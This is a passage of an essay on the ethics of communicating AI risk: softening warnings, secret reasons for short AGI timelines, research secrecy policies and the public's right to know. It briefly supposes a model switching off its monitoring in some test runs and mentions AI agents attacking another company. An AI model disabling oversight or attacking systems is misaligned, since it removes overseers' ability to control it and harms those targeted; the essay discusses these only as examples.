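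The objection is right that some cases are borderline. Cohen counts even calming a nervous person's insecurities as manipulation, and he doubts that manipulation is typically bad, so he would probably accept some messages that Dowding would reject. But other cases are clear. If an evaluator saw a model switch off its monitoring in four runs out of 100 and tells a reporter that it does so "whenever it likes", that is clearly manipulation.

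In the table, "yes" means a practice passes the test, and "unclear" means the answer depends on facts outsiders lack or on what the audience is trying to decide.

| Practice | Speaker believes it | Leaves out nothing needed | Speaker and funder known | Critics can answer | Still works if exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2023 extinction statement | Yes | Unclear: it gave no probabilities | Yes | Yes | Yes |
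| The London truck, before Control AI named its director | Yes | No: Christiano's support for responsible scaling was missing | No | Unclear: they could check the quotations but did not know whom to answer | Unclear |
| Clark's essay | Probably | Unclear: readers might need to know how Anthropic would gain from regulation | Yes | Unclear: much of the evidence is inside the company | Yes |
| Campaigning on jobs while privately fearing extinction more | Unclear: the claim may be sincere, but it is not the main reason | Unclear | Yes, if the campaign names its donors | Yes | Unclear |
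| A short warning that gives the odds and links to a full report | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Quoting Schneider without his last sentence | Unclear: some people may not know it exists | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Publishing 400 pages with a slanted summary | Unclear | No | Yes | Unclear: few people have the time | No |
| Saying "whenever it likes" after four runs in 100 | No | No | Yes | No, if nobody else can test the model | No |

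## Softening the message to keep influence

Some people who fear the danger from AI complain that their colleagues play it down so that officials will keep listening, whereas David Sacks accused Anthropic of exaggerating it. An expert who softens her views to keep officials listening usually says nothing false, and she may be right that they would otherwise ignore her. But if enough experts do this, a government can badly misjudge what its own advisers believe.

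### How a majority view can stay hidden

Softening can keep an opinion out of politics even when most experts hold it:

1. An expert thinks companies should stop trying to build AGI, but expects officials to write her off as a crank if she says so.
2. She tells them that the risks deserve closer monitoring.
3. The officials take this for her real judgement, since they have no other way of learning it.
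4. Other experts notice that hardly anyone respectable calls for a halt, and become more reluctant to call for one themselves.
5. A halt stays outside the Overton window, which seems to confirm that she was wise to keep quiet.

The economist Timur Kuran calls this behaviour preference falsification. Suppose 60 of 100 experts favour a halt. Ten will say so regardless, but the other 50 will wait until at least 20 experts have spoken. Officials hear from ten people and conclude that a halt is a fringe idea. If ten of the cautious experts spoke up anyway, the other 40 would follow, and officials would discover that most experts wanted a halt. Nobody knows how many AI experts, if any, are hiding their support for a halt in this way.

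Softening is also unfair to experts whose views really are moderate. Once officials learn that some people who recommend monitoring secretly want a halt, they can't tell which recommendations to take at face value.

### The fear of crying wolf

Experimental evidence suggests that people hesitate to give warnings that could embarrass them. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 people. In one, 397 Americans imagined being experts on biological risks who believed there was a 5% chance of an extremely dangerous new virus within three years. They could warn society and recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine, without which the virus would kill millions. The researchers told half that their names would be public and half that they would stay anonymous, and assured everyone that decision-makers would take the warning seriously. On a scale from 1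 to 7, willingness to warn averaged 4.56 in the named group and 5.25 in the anonymous group. Concern about blame averaged 4.12 and 2.90, respectively.

The vaccine would be good value. If the virus would kill two million people, a 5% chance of it means 100,000 expected deaths, so the vaccine would cost $100,000 per expected life saved. But there is a 95% chance that the virus would never arrive, and the expert would then seem to have wasted $10 billion.

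In another study, 539 Americans imagined warning of a storm. Some read that it had a 1% chance of killing 100 million people, and others that it had a 99% chance of killing one million. The expected deaths are about the same, but people were more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income to stay anonymous when the storm was the unlikely one. The researchers also asked 500 authors from leading machine learning conferences about two AI risks that were equally important to prepare for. These respondents worried more about being criticised for warning of the unlikely, severe risk. Their worry had some basis, because people in these studies, including judges and lawyers, thought a warning was less justified if the danger did not materialise.

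The warnings in these studies were hypothetical, and even people who had to give their names were, on average, slightly more willing than unwilling to warn. The studies also did not test whether people would soften a warning, or whether officials would believe the softer version. Being wrong later is a different embarrassment from seeming extreme now. Someone who warns of extinction risks both, and she could not be vindicated if it happened because nobody would survive.

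Caviola and colleagues found that a failed warning hurt the warner's reputation less if she had said how unlikely the danger was. So an expert who fears ridicule may be better off saying "5%" than vaguely calling for monitoring. People were also much more willing to warn if others had already done so, as in the example of the 60 experts. *How much should the ideal person cry wolf* argues that people save their alarm for an undeniable danger because they commonly assume they get only one chance to raise it. By then the warning may be of little use.

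### The accusation of 2023

In the essay that started the argument about the London truck, Leahy and Alfour accused many people in AI safety of softening their message. They said these people had told them AGI development should stop, but would ask only for what seemed feasible, because they would lose influence if they demanded something more extreme. Leahy and Alfour called this lying. In their view, hiding a belief is lying if it predictably leads others to believe something false.

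Their main example was responsible scaling policies. They complained that Dario Amodei had used these policies to make a moratorium look extreme, and that ARC, Paul Christiano's research organisation, had called its version a "pragmatic middle ground". They singled out Christiano for "the loudest silence". They wanted ARC and Open Philanthropy to announce that in a sane world all AGI progress would stop, and that if it didn't, there was more than a 10% chance that everyone would die.

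Christiano replied to Leahy and Alfour that he did not think he had ever hidden his views. He said he often pointed out that the risk of catastrophe would be lower if the world could agree to build AI later and more slowly. He usually added that this would be costly and politically difficult, so he expected it to require clearer evidence of danger. He had published his 22% estimate for an AI takeover six months earlier, which supports his claim.

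Ryan Greenblatt, who disclosed that he was friendly with many of the groups under attack, thought the essay ignored how complicated the policy question was. "Stopping" could mean pausing the training of bigger models, or also halting progress in chips and algorithms. He doubted that pausing training alone would help much, because companies could use better chips and algorithms to catch up quickly afterwards. He thought a sufficient pause would be more like asking Nvidia and TSMC, which design and make AI chips, to mostly shut down.

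Greenblatt also doubted that the people accused of hiding this belief actually held it. He thought that if a regulator required responsible scaling policies and companies implemented them well, the risk could fall below 5%. Someone who agrees with him can't honestly say that the risk will stay above 10% unless all progress stops. If Leahy and Alfour had shamed such people into saying so, they would have caused more preference falsification, this time in favour of a halt.

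Eric Neyman objected to the accusation of bad faith. He argued that once people treat each other's words as tactical moves, they can't look for the truth together, so nobody should make that accusation without very strong evidence. He thought the essay offered very little evidence against Christiano, and he was right, because Leahy and Alfour quoted no private remark of Christiano's that contradicted a public one.

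Their broader complaint holds up better. Greenblatt agreed that it was "sketchy" to avoid saying true things in order to stay respectable and gain power. Eli Tyre, who had talked to people in and around AI policy while evaluating grants, thought many of them said only what they believed but left out whatever sounded too strange. For example, they might argue for regulation by warning of AI-designed bioweapons but not mention an AI takeover. Another commenter recalled a senior figure in AI governance calling the 2023 open letter for a pause stupid because it would make later policy work harder. These are anecdotes, but they come from people who knew the field well and disagreed about the essay.

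Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said he would press a magic button to stop AGI progress for 50 years if he had one. But he did not think it very important for everyone to say this publicly, mainly because he doubted that a general pause imposed by governments would be good policy. He argued that climate scientists had helped their cause by saying that climate change was real, but that pressing them to endorse an end to economic growth had hurt it. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* quotes a later post in which he put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". Leahy and Alfour wanted company safety staff to say something close to this about the risk, but also to call for a stop.

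Hubinger's distinction between risks and policies is useful. If Dahl was right that technical experts have no special knowledge of which risks a country should accept, the public has a stronger claim to hear safety researchers' estimates of the risks than to hear which laws those researchers favour.

### Soares's case for courage

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares urged people, especially those who work in AI policy, to say what they actually believe about the danger "loudly and often". He thinks listeners easily notice embarrassment. If a speaker seems ashamed of believing that AI could cause extinction, they will treat the belief as shameful, but they are more likely to take the threat seriously if she presents it as obvious and serious. He also suspects that people mistake their own discomfort at saying something unusual for evidence that listeners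 would react badly.

If Soares is right, an adviser could soften her message for years without finding out whether she needed to. But he is generalising from his own conversations, and he has strong views about what people should conclude. One reader replied that he knew nobody who spoke timidly to elected officials for this reason, but another found this claim very hard to believe. To help settle whether Soares is right, researchers could have an actor deliver the same warning apologetically to some people and matter-of-factly to others.

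Speakers who are unsure could also mislead people by following advice to sound confident. A researcher who thinks the chance of catastrophe is somewhere between 5% and 50% should give that range without apologising for it, rather than imitate the tone of someone who is certain.

### What happened when MPs heard the word "extinction"

ControlAI, the group behind the truck, has since tried being frank with British politicians. In *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* (February 2026), Alfour, who devised the strategy, reported that the group had briefed more than 150 lawmakers in just over a year. Of these, 112 supported its campaign by backing a statement that mentions the risk of extinction, warns that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems.

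García Martínez leads the group's work with Parliament. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she writes that when she and her colleagues first showed the statement to MPs and their staff, they heard that "Nobody will add their name to a statement with the word extinction in it." The first ten supporters were the hardest to find. After 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began introducing their colleagues, and recruitment became easier.

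ControlAI reported these figures itself and had no comparison group. A critic who commented on Alfour's essay counted only 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among the supporters. The other supporters sat in the House of Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. He did not find 35 signatures impressive, since 33 MPs had signed a motion about the dangers of chatbots. He looked up five of the MPs and found only one who had spoken about superintelligence.

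*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza and a co-author, gives newer figures. Both writers disclose that they belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI. By 5 May 2026 the campaign had 125 supporters, 93 of them at Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses. About 48.5% of politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. This is well below the three in four that Alfour's totals might suggest, because some people signed without a meeting. At the end of July, Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, still gave the number as "more than 125", so growth may have slowed.

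The assessment compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate bill, won the support of 246 parliamentarians in about five and a half years. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in a year, but polls already showed 61% of the public on its side. ControlAI did well for a team with about three people working on Parliament. But the comparison can't show how the same team would have done with the same MPs if it hadn't mentioned extinction. ControlAI could have tested this by using a milder message in a randomly chosen half of its meetings, though it would presumably have refused on principle.

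The campaign has since asked for more. In September 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. ControlAI had drafted it, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it and that the government declined. But according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), Burnham later told a committee of MPs that AI was at a "tipping point" and could create significant harm. He might well have said this without ControlAI, since OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July and his government's AI Security Institute thought AI could outrun human control.

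The people who told García Martínez that no politician would sign were wrong. This is good evidence against keeping quiet about extinction for fear that every official will stop listening, but much weaker evidence that speaking frankly about it gets laws passed.

### The case for working quietly

Anton Leicht argued in 2025 against building a popular movement for AI safety, which he fears would waste the experts' credibility. A strong case for quiet work can start from that concern. Officials need technical advice from people they don't regard as campaigners. If the experts become the respectable wing of a protest movement, opponents can portray even a modest testing requirement as a step towards a ban. The movement would also need supporters who care mainly about jobs, children or data centres, and the experts could not then control what it demanded. It might win a popular law that did nothing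 about catastrophe, and divide parties that had cooperated on the subject. A few trusted advisers might get some useful rules passed. California's SB 53 is law, whereas Sobel's bill has no government backing, and bills of its kind rarely pass.

Whether quiet work is better depends on how much a frank demand would hurt the chances of a modest law. Suppose a ban would cut the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points and a modest law would cut it by one. If experts ask only for the modest law, it has a 50% chance of passing, so the expected reduction is 0.5 points. If they also say they want a ban, the ban has a 3% chance of passing and the modest law's chance falls to 40%. The expected reduction is then

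0.03 × 10 + 0.40 × 1 = 0.7 points,

so frankness is better. But if frankness cut the modest law's chance to 10%, the expected reduction would be only 0.4 points, and experts who cared only about results would do better to keep quiet. Nobody has good estimates of these numbers. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's director, would also dispute the benefit of the modest law. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he claims that merely slowing down would do nothing to reduce the threat of extinction.

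Leicht's argument is about organising the public, so it doesn't imply that an expert should mislead a senator. She could refuse to join any campaign and still tell every official how dangerous she thinks AI is. Working quietly with officials arguably requires this candour more than campaigning does, because it relies on their trusting her. If a leaked email showed that she had recommended monitoring while privately wanting a halt, she would lose the influence she had softened her message to protect.

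### When silence about a policy deceives

Leahy and Alfour's definition of lying covers too much. Daniel Filan gave the example of a man who takes iron supplements once a week and doesn't mention it. Other people will wrongly assume that he takes none, but nobody would call him a liar. Filan appealed to Paul Grice, a philosopher who studied what people can expect of each other in conversation. On this approach, silence deceives when the listener could reasonably expect the speaker to mention what she left out, which depends on what the speaker is there to do.

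If a senator asks an expert whether companies should stop building AGI, he can expect her to tell him what she thinks or admit that she would rather not say. If she replied only that monitoring should improve, she would deceive him, even if she believes what she says.

Real exchanges are often less clear. At a Senate hearing in 2023, Senator Gary Peters asked three witnesses about "apocalyptic" risks from AI and when they might arise. Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND Corporation, answered that he didn't know and the question was very difficult. Oliver Habryka suggested that, under a strict definition, this would be a lie if Matheny was privately more worried than he sounded. Arthur Conmy thought Matheny had taken the question to be about timing. Ben Pace noted that the other two witnesses had already played down apocalyptic risks, and concluded that Matheny had avoided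 the question without actively misleading anyone. None of them showed what Matheny privately believed, so they could not establish that he had deceived the Senate. But he could easily have removed the doubt by stressing, as Tyre suggested, how hard such forecasts are and adding that, in his best judgement, the concerns were credible.

Expert witnesses also have a duty to volunteer information, because legislators invite them for their judgement and may not know what to ask. If the thirty evaluators testify about a licensing bill and believe it would leave most of the danger in place, they should say so even if no one asks. One of them might say that the bill would cut the chance of a catastrophe from 20% to 18%, that she supports it, and that she would prefer a halt. If she leaves out her preference for a halt, legislators will probably assume she thinks the bill is enough.

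Campaigners who are building a coalition have more freedom to soften their message. A reader of Leahy and Alfour's essay imagined a campaigner who wants a $20 hourly minimum wage but asks for $15 because it is more likely to pass. She deceives nobody as long as she is honest about preferring $20, and she needn't say so on every leaflet. ControlAI did something similar when it collected signatures for binding regulation and argued for a ban as politicians came to understand the issue. That was fair if its aim of preventing superintelligence was public and its staff did not deny it. But a campaigner who privately wants a moratorium goes too far if she calls others extremists for demanding one.

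ControlAI has faced a version of the accusation it makes against others. Habryka said he suspected that its past campaign against deepfakes was mainly meant to slow AI down. Alfour denied that the campaign was misleading. ControlAI's staff could honestly campaign against deepfakes without mentioning extinction on every page if they really thought deepfakes were a serious problem. But if they thought deepfakes hardly mattered, they were misleading the public in much the way Alfour objects to.

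An expert may both campaign with a coalition and testify to a committee. Her allies can reasonably ask her to keep to the agreed demand in their leaflets, but they shouldn't ask her to do so when she testifies to a committee that invited her as an independent expert. If they insist, she should turn down the invitation or tell the committee that she is speaking for the coalition.

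## Secret reasons for believing that AGI is near

If an expert tells a committee that AGI may be only a few years away, someone will probably ask how she knows. She might reply that her reasons are too dangerous to share because they would help people build it. That could be true, but the committee still has to decide how much to believe her, and it would hear the same reply from an expert who had talked herself into a mistake or who needed a grant.

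### Why it can be dangerous to say that something works

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) catalogues the ways in which true information can do harm. A data hazard is a dangerous set of details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without the details, because a competent builder can work them out. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to facts that are already public. A terrorist has many ways to attack, and experts who publicly worry about one of them may help him choose. Al-Qaeda reportedly began to explore biological weapons after learning that American officials were afraid of them.

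Bostrom adds that merely showing that something is possible can make others more likely to do it. Suppose a rival laboratory could spend $1 billion trying to build a new kind of model, which would be worth $4 billion if the attempt worked. The attempt is worth making only if its chance of success is above 25%. If the laboratory's managers put the chance at 10%, they expect to lose $600 million and don't try. If they then learn that somebody else has built such a model, they might raise their estimate to 70% and expect to gain $1.8 billion, even if they learn nothing about the method. Their engineers will also be slower to give up after a failed experiment, since they know that some approach works.

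How much this justifies the thirty evaluators in hiding their result depends on what rivals already think. If the managers had put the chance at 60% before hearing it, they would already be building the model, and the result would at most make them hurry.

Concealing an idea can also draw attention to it, since, as Bostrom points out, an enemy who notices the attempt may infer that the idea is valuable. When American officials justified the Space Shuttle with implausible claims of savings, Soviet planners apparently concluded that it must have a secret use, and built a copy. Similarly, an expert who announces that she has secret reasons for expecting AGI soon creates some of the risk of disclosing them, because she tells rivals that there is something to find. But legislators benefit very little, because they still cannot examine her reasons.

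Bostrom did not try to weigh these hazards against the benefits of information, and he thought the best response was often to act as though the hazard did not exist. He also warned that policies restricting information have often served special interests. He quoted the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who thought that for many insiders access to classified information was "the chief source of their power".

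### The physicists who tried to keep fission quiet

People who favour secrecy about AI often cite Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-American physicist. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), he thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. By early 1939 physicists knew that uranium atoms could split. If each split released neutrons, these might split further atoms, and a bomb might be possible. In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled writing to the French physicist Frédéric Joliot on 2 February to propose that physicists in England, France and America discuss the matter privately, and publish nothing about it if splitting uranium did turn out to release neutrons.

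In March Szilard met Edward Teller and Enrico Fermi to decide whether to publish their own papers on the subject. Szilard and Teller were against it. Fermi was in favour, but according to Szilard he said this was a democracy and he would accept the majority's view. Within a day or two they learned that Joliot's group was publishing anyway. Szilard's circle also enlisted the Danish physicist Niels Bohr to help seek a wider agreement. Smyth reports in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* that leading American and British physicists agreed to stop publishing, but Joliot refused. The physicists' self-censorship took more than another year to become fairly complete, according to Physics Today's *Scientists with a secret*.

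The physicists' secrecy seems to have helped at the time. In 1940 physicists at Columbia University found that pure graphite absorbed few neutrons, so this cheap material could be used to control a chain reaction. They kept their measurement secret. German physicists gave up on graphite after a measurement by Walther Bothe suggested that it would not work. If they had read the American result, they might have realised their mistake.

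However, this precedent is narrow, because the physicists hid a measurement but not the possibility of a bomb. *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a survey of the press coverage of 1939, describes it as common knowledge that such a bomb had come closer. Szilard also drafted the 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein told the United States government about the possibility and urged it to start building a bomb. The AI equivalent would be to withhold a training method while telling both the government and the public that AGI may be near.

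A defender of secrecy could point out that public knowledge achieved little in 1939, since *Nuclear Fission* also found that thinking about what the bomb would mean was neither widespread nor deep. The American government later hid the whole bomb project from voters and nearly all of Congress. But wartime officials made that decision, and it is hard to know what voters would have thought of the project if they had known about it.

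### How MIRI and Conjecture decided what to hide

In 2018 MIRI announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the organisation unless staff decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

Nate Soares explained the danger of publishing by comparing two kinds of insight. Interval arithmetic, which keeps track of rounding errors, makes calculations more reliable but cannot speed them up, so MIRI could safely publish a similar insight about AI. An insight like probability theory would be riskier to publish, because although probability theory cannot by itself pick out the cats in a set of pictures, it was central to discovering the methods that can. MIRI's researchers, who hoped to understand intelligent systems well enough to make them safe, could not tell in advance which kind of insight they would have.

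He also reported that researchers avoided ideas they had not yet checked for danger, and thought more freely in private, when everyone knew that nothing would be shared. Other reasons had little to do with hazards. MIRI was in a hurry, explaining half-formed ideas took time, and outsiders had gained little from the ideas it had already published.

Soares openly acknowledged that MIRI would get less criticism from outsiders and find it harder to recruit, and that donors would have more trouble judging whether its work deserved support. In December 2020 he wrote that the research programme had "largely failed". Until then outsiders had only MIRI's word that the work was promising. MIRI deserves credit for admitting the failure, but nobody outside MIRI could have spotted it earlier.

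The AI start-up Conjecture published a more detailed policy, which sorts projects into three levels.

| Level | Who may know | How it can become more open |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Only people on a written list | Everyone on the project and a designated coordinator must agree to make it private |
| Private | Members of specified groups, such as another safety organisation | Everyone on the project must agree to make it public, as must a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
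| Public | Anyone | |

Conjecture's staff are supposed to start a project as secret if it could conceivably help anyone build more capable AI. They must also keep quiet about their interest in a published technique for training models faster, because their interest might attract other people to it, which is known as an attention hazard. Conjecture also limits secret projects to a few people to reduce the risk of leaks.

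Conjecture restricts the policy to information that would speed up AGI and explicitly excludes "PR hazards" and "reputational hazards", so an employee could not use it to hide an embarrassing result. If someone asks, staff should admit that they are following a secrecy policy and explain why, which is a good example of second-order publicity. But they should not volunteer this, and ideally only people who need to know will learn how many secret projects there are.

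The coordinator is Connor Leahy, and the next in line is Gabriel Alfour, who later accused colleagues in AI safety of lying about their beliefs. That accusation is consistent with his role, because he and Leahy think people should hide techniques that would help to build AGI but announce how dangerous they expect it to be. MIRI's policy, too, applied to research results and did not stop its staff from giving warnings.

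### When the most optimistic group decides

Even if most groups that know a dangerous secret keep it, another may release it. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference.

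Suppose five groups each know how to do something that would in fact be harmful to publish, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one group publishes is

1 − (1 − 0.1)⁵ = 1 − 0.59 = 41%.

With ten groups, the chance would be 65%, even though nobody in the example is selfish or biased. The group with the most optimistic estimate decides for everyone, and the more groups there are, the more optimistic that estimate is likely to be. The chance would be lower if the groups tended to make the same mistakes, and only 10% if they always did.

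Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should be less ready to act alone. They could share their evidence and reasoning, although this may be impossible when the evidence itself is hazardous. Or each could imagine that she is the most optimistic of the group, and ask whether she would still go ahead. They could also vote. If the five groups followed the majority, a harmful release would require at least three of them to be wrong at once, and its chance would fall to about 1%. Fermi was following this kind of rule when he gave way to Szilard and Teller.

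By the same arithmetic, vetoes can block a release that would do good. If each of five people can veto a harmless publication, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, the chance that at least one of them vetoes it is again 41%. If all thirty evaluators had a veto, it would be 96%. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the reverse case of the same problem. It is a reason to be wary of rules like Conjecture's, which let one member of a project keep it from becoming public.

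One of their real cases shows another harm that conformity might do. Until the late 1970s the governments that had the hydrogen bomb all kept its mechanism secret. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked it out and published it. They thought secrecy allowed a security elite to make nuclear policy without proper public scrutiny, and that ending this was worth the risk of helping other countries build the bomb. Most of the people who know a secret may have an interest in keeping it, and in that case the person who reveals it may be the only one acting for everybody else. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history does not support their principle.

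The curse therefore gives the thirty evaluators a reason to consult other informed people before publishing something dangerous. It is much less relevant to whether they should warn legislators, because it does not show that a warning would do harm.

### Jessica Taylor's objection

In 2019 Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, attacked the practice of claiming secret reasons for thinking that AGI was near. Her objection runs roughly as follows:

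1. Some people say that AGI will probably arrive soon, but that they can't explain why without helping to bring it closer.
2. Outsiders cannot check reasons they have never seen.
3. The claim that AGI is near can attract money and attention whether or not it is true.
4. So outsiders should not believe it just because people who seem well informed say it.

She called the overall pattern a scam, but did not think it required anyone to lie on purpose. She compared it to Bernie Madoff's fraud, and said such schemes work the same way however conscious the people running them are of what they are doing.

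Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, thought "scam" was an unfair word for honest reports of unconsciously biased reasoning. He agreed that businesses were probably too optimistic about how soon AGI would arrive. But most people he knew who expected it soon worked for nonprofits, and he thought Taylor could have written an equally convincing essay about biases in the other direction. If someone lists reasons people are biased towards the Democratic Party, he said, we learn little about the party's merits unless she also considers biases towards the Republicans. Another commenter argued that long timelines were then the respectable view in AI, because researchers feared that hype would make funding collapse, as it had before.

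Alexander was right that we can't use a list of motives to predict when AGI will arrive. Nonprofits have motives too, since people are more likely to pay a think tank for advice about a technology if they believe it is dangerous. Soares expected secrecy to make fundraising harder, but this doesn't necessarily contradict Taylor, because secrecy could put off donors who want to inspect the work and still impress donors who already trust the people doing it.

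Later events favour the people who expected rapid progress. One of the sceptics in the discussion returned six years later to say that she had badly underestimated AI's practical impact and that its boosters had been right about the direction. This does not answer Taylor's point about checking, because a listener in 2019 could not have told a good secret argument from a bad one that happened to reach the right conclusion.

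Secrecy can also distort a debate in the opposite direction. In one commenter's hypothetical, Alice avoids discussing biological weapons in public for fear of giving terrorists ideas. Somebody who thinks her fears are overblown then writes an essay arguing that such weapons are too difficult to use. Alice can't refute it without explaining how to use them, so she says nothing and the public becomes complacent.

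Somebody trustworthy could perhaps look at Alice's reasons and report back, but Vaniver, a commenter who then worked at MIRI, doubted that there was anyone whom everyone trusted. Vaniver's own trust in potential checkers often rested on private information, such as having talked to them and found them sensible. Taylor agreed that nobody was universally trusted, but thought that two people who disagreed could look for a third whom both trusted. Although that may work for two people, it is harder for a legislature, which would need checkers that rival parties accepted, and an ordinary citizen cannot arrange a checker for herself.

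### How much should a listener believe?

Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI is near. An expert tells her that it is, for reasons too dangerous to share. The legislator reckons that experts like this one would make the claim 90% of the time if AGI were near, and 60% of the time if it were not, because some would be mistaken and others would be responding to incentives. By Bayes' rule, her estimate should rise to

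(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.66 = 27%.

The claim should barely change the legislator's estimate, even if the expert is completely certain and the legislator thinks her perfectly sincere. The size of the change should depend on how much more often the legislator would hear the claim if it were true than if it were false. If experts would make the claim only 20% of the time when it was false, the legislator's estimate should rise to 53%.

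Hearing the claim from more people should raise an outsider's estimate only if they have separate reasons for believing it. Five experts who had reached it independently would raise her estimate to about 65%, but if all five were repeating the same secret argument from the same friend, it would stay at 27%. She usually can't tell which is the case.

Now suppose an independent checker examines the secret reasons. He confirms 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones. If he confirms this claim, the legislator's estimate should go from 27% to

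(0.27 × 0.9) / (0.27 × 0.9 + 0.73 × 0.1) = 77%.

So the checker can tell the legislator a great deal without revealing the secret, provided he rejects most false claims. If he shared the expert's outlook and confirmed 60% of false claims, the legislator should raise her estimate only to 36%. She also needs to hear about refusals. Suppose the expert can privately approach three strict checkers and will mention only that somebody confirmed the claim. A false claim then has a 27% chance of being confirmed by at least one of them, and the legislator should raise her estimate only to 58%. She should ask who else has seen the evidence, and ideally she should choose the checker herself.

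Experts can make their claims more useful even if no one checks their secret evidence. A commenter on Taylor's essay suggested that they publish their probabilities for when AGI will arrive and say roughly how much of their reasoning they are withholding. For example, an expert might say that she puts the chance of AGI within five years at 40%, and would put it at 30% without her secret evidence. She would reveal very little to a rival, but legislators could see that most of her view rests on things they can examine, and could later judge her by her record.

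### Recipes, capabilities, timelines and risk estimates

"Too dangerous to share" poorly describes most of what an expert knows about AGI. Some of it would help a rival enormously but hardly help voters, while the opposite is true of other parts.

| Kind of information | Example | Hazard if published | Public interest | Sensible default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | A technique for training models faster | High, since rivals can use it at once | Low, since few voters need it to judge a law | Withhold it, but let checkers see it |
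| Capabilities | A model can do months of research unaided | Moderate, and low if rivals already have similar models | High, since it may decide how a legislator votes | Publish the fact without the method, after a short delay if necessary |
| Timelines | A 40% chance of AGI within five years | Low for the number, higher for reasons that contain a recipe | High, since laws take years to pass | Publish the number and every reason that is safe |
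| Risk estimates | A 10% chance that AGI would cause a catastrophe | Low, unless the estimate points to a particular weapon | Very high, since voters would bear the risk | Publish |

Some reasons for believing that AGI is near also contain information about how to build it. An expert might expect AGI soon because she has noticed that two existing techniques would work well together. If she explained this, she would also be showing others how to build it. She can still publish an estimate, such as "within five years", without revealing which techniques to combine.

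Capabilities are the hardest case, because the hazard and the public interest can both be substantial. A result that would persuade a doubtful rival to spend $1 billion might also change a committee's vote. The group could tell the committee in confidence, but then voters couldn't judge the committee's decision. A short delay before disclosure, under a published rule, is probably the best compromise.

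Some experts would keep timelines secret, as they would recipes, because they think any talk of AGI being close encourages people to race towards it. That was a more serious worry when few people with money had considered the possibility. Once several companies are openly trying to build AGI and telling investors that they expect to succeed, one more expert who agrees can't add much to the race. But a legislator who might have dismissed the companies' forecasts as advertising may still learn something from her estimate.

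### After AGI timelines became public

MIRI itself has moved towards openness. In 2024 it announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. Its leaders had lost most of their hope that technical work could succeed in time. They had found that the public and policymakers took warnings of extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected, and mostly responded reasonably. At a 2023 Senate forum attended by MIRI's chief executive, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer began by asking attendees how likely they thought a doomsday was.

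In the same announcement, MIRI described candid communication as a good default and gave the results of a poll of most of its researchers. Their median forecast was that AGI would arrive in nine years, though one expected it to take 52. MIRI could publish these figures without revealing any technique, and readers could see that its staff disagreed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, has also come to favour openness.

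Experts who expect AGI soon can now argue from published tests and from models that anyone can try. A legislator who hears that the real reasons are secret should therefore ask what can be concluded from the public evidence alone, and why the expert needs more. Sometimes the expert will have a good answer, because companies keep their most capable systems in-house and a few outsiders have seen what those systems can do.

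In 2019, secret reasons for expecting AGI were often arguments about which techniques might work, and a checker could only say whether he found them persuasive. The thirty evaluators have watched a model do months of research, so a checker with access to the same model could give it a new project and see whether it succeeds.

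## The public's right to know what AI companies have built

The developer, not the thirty evaluators, built the model that can do months of research unaided, and the developer could tell the public about it directly. So far, the case for disclosure has mostly concerned what lawmakers and voters need when they are deciding on a law. A simpler argument, which applies even when no legislature is considering anything, is that people have a claim to know about a serious danger that somebody else creates for them.

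### Risk without consent

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued in 2003 that we have a right not to be exposed to danger by other people, though other considerations can override it. If this right were absolute, nobody would be allowed to drive, because every driver slightly endangers pedestrians. Hansson thinks exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. A pedestrian, for example, accepts the risk from other people's cars partly because ambulances and buses use the same roads.

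A surgeon can ask a patient to consent to a risk, but an AI company can't ask eight billion people. The argument for a right to know starts from this difficulty:

1. A company that builds a dangerous model exposes outsiders to a risk without their consent.
2. Since it cannot ask them all, the exposure is acceptable only if they have some other protection, such as safety laws, courts or public pressure.
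3. People can use these protections only against dangers they know about.
4. A model can endanger outsiders before anyone can buy it, because thieves may steal it or the company may lose control of it.
5. So the company owes the public information about a serious danger from the time it arises, even if it never sells the model.

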